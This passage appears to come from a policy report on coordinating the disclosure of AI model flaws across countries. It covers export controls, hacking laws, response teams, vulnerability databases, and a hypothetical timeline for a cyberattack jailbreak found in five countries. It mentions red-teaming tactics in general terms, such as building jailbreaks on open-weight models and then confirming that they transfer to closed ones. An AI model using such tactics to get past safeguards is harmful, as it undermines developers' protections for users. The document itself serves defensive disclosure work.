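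### The 2017 change to export controls

Western export controls could once have caused similar trouble. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries, including the United States, the UK, Japan and most of the EU, to control exports of weapons and of technology with military uses. In 2013 its members extended the controls to technology for developing "intrusion software", which roughly means software that gets past a device's defenses to take data or run an attacker's instructions. A finder who sent a foreign vendor a detailed report with attack code might have needed an export license. In 2015 HP pulled out of sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications.

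In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted vulnerability disclosure from their export controls on intrusion software technology. Katie Moussouris helped negotiate the change as part of the US delegation. The exemption covers reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it or for coordinating the fix, and analyzing it with them. Each country has to put the change into its own law, and the United States did so in rules that took effect in 2022.

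Most jailbreaks don't need the exemption, because a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a question is probably not technology for developing intrusion software. Some dangerous capability findings may need it. Suppose a model writes working attack code for a hospital's record system. An evaluator can rely on the exemption when sending the code to the company that makes the record system, because that company will repair the system. The exemption less clearly covers sending the same code to the AI developer, which can restrict the model but can't repair the hospital's software. The evaluator can avoid the question by removing the working code from the developer's copy of the report.

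The exemption doesn't apply to the separate controls on biological, chemical and nuclear technology. An evaluator whose report contains correct technical details on those subjects may need a license to send it abroad, even to the developer, the one company that could fix the model. The evaluator should get legal advice before sending any answers. Meanwhile, the evaluator can tell the developer which subject area is affected and how often the method works. Governments can also impose new controls at short notice, as the United States did with Fable 5.

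### The legal risk of testing

An evaluator can break the law before finding a flaw to report. Hacking laws generally make it a crime to access a computer without authorization, but they differ in how they treat people who do so to improve security.

| Place | Main law | Protection for good-faith research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Justice Department policy against prosecution since 2022 |
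| United Kingdom | Computer Misuse Act 1990 | No specific defense |
| European Union | National laws based on a 2013 directive | Varies by country |
| Japan | Unauthorized Computer Access Act of 1999 | No specific exception |

Under the American policy, federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing or states from prosecuting. It was written for security flaws, so a test for bias or dangerous knowledge may fall outside it. Copyright law also limits breaking digital locks. Its temporary exemptions for security research were up for renewal in autumn 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend a new exemption for research on generative AI, partly because the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans, came mainly from companies' control of their platforms.

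For years, British researchers have asked for a legal defense. In September 2026, the House of Lords was considering an amendment that would require a review of such a defense. Even if the amendment passes, a review is only a first step. In the meantime, a British evaluator has to rely on the company's permission and the prosecutor's judgment.

An EU directive requires countries to criminalize serious cases of intentional access that breaches a security measure, but lets them decide much of the rest. Since 2023, Belgium has protected good-faith researchers who meet certain conditions. For example, they must report promptly to the national cybersecurity center and may not publish without its agreement. The need for agreement could conflict with a publication date set by a coordinator abroad.

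Japan's law forbids using another person's login or sending information to a computer to get around its access controls. In 2005 a Tokyo court convicted a Kyoto University researcher who had used a flaw in a website to access personal data and then demonstrated the method at a security event. *ソフトウエア製品等の脆弱性関連情報に関する取扱規程* (2017), a notice from the economy ministry (METI), recommends how to handle information about vulnerabilities in software products and web applications, but following it doesn't make it legal to find a flaw by breaking in.

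How these laws apply to jailbreaks is uncertain. An evaluator normally has an account and permission to send the model prompts. Getting the model to answer a prompt it should refuse breaks the company's terms, but it may not count as entering a computer without permission. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren* makes a criminal case harder, because it held that people don't exceed authorized access by misusing information they are entitled to reach. An evaluator who hijacks an AI agent and reads a stranger's files has a much weaker defense in any of these places.

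Testing an open-weight model on the evaluator's own computer carries the least risk under hacking law, since nobody else's system is involved. An evaluator who suspects that a jailbreak will transfer to a closed model can develop it on the open one, then send the closed model only a few prompts to confirm it. If the closed model runs on servers abroad, the evaluator may have to consider that country's law as well as the law at home.

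### How national response teams work together

A national computer emergency response team, usually called a CERT or CSIRT, handles security problems for its country. Many of these teams belong to FIRST, an international forum that CERT/CC helped found. FIRST maintains color labels that mark how widely a recipient may share a message, but a label doesn't override a law that requires the recipient to report.

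CERT/CC also works with a looser group of coordinators in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands. They sometimes share vulnerability information to reach companies that one team would miss. In Japan, a government agency, IPA, receives reports, and the response team, JPCERT/CC, contacts the makers. Such a team can speak to a local company in the company's own language and may already know its security staff. Manion doubted that a single global coordinator could handle nearly every case involving several companies, and suggested a more formal network instead.

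The EU has begun to build a system for coordinating disclosure across borders. Each member country names a response team to coordinate disclosure. When a team receives a report under the Cyber Resilience Act, the team normally passes it to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is on sale. The team can delay this for security reasons, for example while coordinated disclosure is under way. Without that delay, a report made in the Netherlands could reach more than 20 governments within days.

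China's CNCERT/CC has incident-response arrangements with at least 31 foreign teams, but Cary and Del Rosso found no public list of them. It is unclear whether the contracts let CNCERT/CC collect vulnerability information. A team in a coordinator's own network could therefore also be a CNCERT/CC partner, and a coordinator that wants to keep details within its network should first ask each team whether it has to share them with CNCERT/CC.

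A Chinese developer may worry about what Western agencies would do with a report, much as an American developer may worry about the ministry in Beijing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency, and the United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence use. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* says the American process generally favors disclosure, but that may not reassure a Chinese developer.

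### Separate vulnerability databases

Several databases besides the CVE list now catalog software flaws. ENISA opened a European one in 2025, and GCVE, a decentralized system with roots in Luxembourg, issues its own identifiers. In China, CNCERT/CC runs one database, the Ministry of State Security runs another, and the industry ministry runs a system that includes the new one for AI products. The operators of the State Security database reported a surge of AI-related vulnerabilities over ten days in late March 2026, according to Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026).

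Having two numbers for one flaw does little harm if each record points to the other. GCVE's *CVE-2025-14747* (2025), about a flaw in a Ningyuanda device, carries a GCVE number with the same digits as the CVE identifier, so someone who knows either number can find the flaw.

Matching records is harder for a jailbreak, which has no faulty file or version number to compare. If an American database describes a method as role-play and a Chinese one describes the harmful answers it produced, people may not notice that both entries concern the same flaw. Severity ratings may not match either. Entries in CNCERT/CC's database often lack a standard score, and CIRCL's *New AI Model for Chinese Vulnerability Severity in Vulnerability-Lookup!* describes a tool that estimates severity from the Chinese text. The estimate is only low, medium or high, but it gives a team that can't read the entry some idea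 of the severity.

The databases may also differ in what they accept. NVIDIA would keep most AI models out of the CVE list, while the Chinese ministry's database is meant to collect flaws in AI products. A jailbreak of a Chinese open-weight model could appear there without having a CVE identifier. A bank in Paris that runs the model and checks only the CVE list would then miss it.

Databases could also publish the same flaw on different dates. CNCERT/CC's database disclosed fewer flaws after the 2021 rules, and its entries on industrial control systems almost stopped in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso think CNCERT/CC was probably waiting for patches before publishing. A database with that policy might never publish a flaw in an open-weight model, because a complete repair might never come. The lead coordinator can reduce these problems by publishing one record that describes the method in general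 terms, lists the models and test dates, and gives every identifier assigned to the flaw.

### The government AI institutes

The international network of government AI institutes would be a natural place to report flaws, since its members already test models, but it doesn't include China. The network compares testing methods and runs joint exercises, but it doesn't appear to have published any procedure for telling other members, or a developer abroad, about a flaw.

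In the nearest working arrangement, the British and American institutes report flaws directly to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Policy Pulse* notes that the American agreements are voluntary. A bill introduced in August 2026 would set requirements for some of them, but its text wasn't available when the newsletter came out. Such agreements don't help an institute in Nairobi that finds a flaw in a model whose developer it has never dealt with.

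A useful procedure could be short. Each institute would name a contact, acknowledge reports within a working day, and promise to use them only for defense. The institute that received a finding first would choose a coordinator and tell the others which models were affected, without sending the method. Institutes would also have to state in advance which agencies they must tell. An institute that can't promise to keep details from its country's intelligence services could still be told which models were affected.

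### One flaw in five countries

Suppose that in March 2027 an evaluator in Tokyo finds a jailbreak that gets models to help with cyberattacks. It works on an American company's closed model and on a Chinese developer's open-weight model, which a company in Amsterdam hosts for European customers. A team in London finds the same method three days later. CERT/CC leads the case, and everyone follows the same publication date, 14 days after CERT/CC notifies the companies.

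| Date | Who learns what | Legal effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, March 1 | The Tokyo evaluator sends the method to CERT/CC and a summary to JPCERT/CC | No reporting clock starts |
| Tuesday, March 2 | CERT/CC confirms the finding | None |
| Wednesday, March 3 | The American developer and the Dutch host get the method; the Chinese developer gets a notice with the severity and the publication date | The Chinese developer may have to report what it knows by March 5 |
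| Thursday, March 4 | The London team reports the method to the American developer, which refers it to CERT/CC | None |
| Monday, March 8 | Filters in California and Amsterdam pass their first tests; the Chinese developer gets the method; response teams in the US, the UK, Japan and the Netherlands get a summary | The method may reach the Chinese ministry by March 10 |
| Monday, March 15 | Both finders test the final repairs | None |
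| Wednesday, March 17 | CERT/CC publishes, crediting both finders | The embargo ends |

The most debatable choice is to give the Chinese developer the method five days late. If the developer received everything on March 3, the details could reach a government by March 5, when the American model might still be open to the attack. By March 8 the method is much less useful. Manion describes a similar practice in ordinary disclosure, in which coordinators tell a company later if its disclosure policy conflicts with the embargo.

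The delay puts users of the Chinese developer's own service at risk, because the service has no filter against the method for those five days. The developer may also resent the delay and cooperate less next time. CERT/CC can make the delay easier to accept by applying the same rule to anyone who must pass details on, including a European host that does business in China, and by saying so publicly. If the jailbreak worked only on the open-weight model, CERT/CC would have little reason to wait, because a capable attacker could remove that model's refusals anyway.

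The London team's discovery shows why a lead coordinator matters. If the team had tested only the American model and dealt only with its developer, it might have published on March 9, as soon as the repair to that model worked. Customers of the Chinese service would then have faced a public method one day after the developer received it. The second discovery, like the rediscovery calculation for closed models, suggests that others may find the method soon, so CERT/CC should ask the companies whether they can finish before March 17.

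An attack would change the schedule. Suppose that on March 11 the American developer learns that someone used the jailbreak through its phone app to disrupt a hospital in Lyon. If the app and the flaw fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the developer must send a warning by March 12 and more details by March 14. If the disruption is serious enough to report under the AI Act, and the developer follows the code of practice, its first report to the AI Office is due by March 13. These reports wouldn't make the flaw public, but many more people would know about it. CERT/CC should then publish a general warning within a day or two, without including the prompts.

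A company could also try to stop publication in court, as Volkswagen did with the Megamos Crypto paper. The London team is the most exposed to a British injunction, which might not bind the evaluator in Tokyo or CERT/CC in Pittsburgh. All three should agree beforehand on what the other two will do if a court bars one of them from publishing.

The March 17 disclosure date also needs a specific time, because March 17 begins in Tokyo 13 hours before it begins in Washington. Publishing at 14:00 UTC would mean 10 a.m. in Washington, 3 p.m. in Amsterdam and 10 p.m. in Beijing. The choice of week matters too, because China's rules forbid publishing vulnerabilities during major national events without the police ministry's approval. The National People's Congress usually meets for about a week from March 5, so an earlier date might have kept the Chinese developer out of the joint announcement.

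If the Chinese developer won't deal with CERT/CC, Japan's coordination center, JPCERT/CC, could correspond with it while CERT/CC kept the schedule. The two centers would have to agree in writing that only CERT/CC can change the publication date. Otherwise, the developer could negotiate an extension with JPCERT/CC while the American company prepared to publish on the original date.
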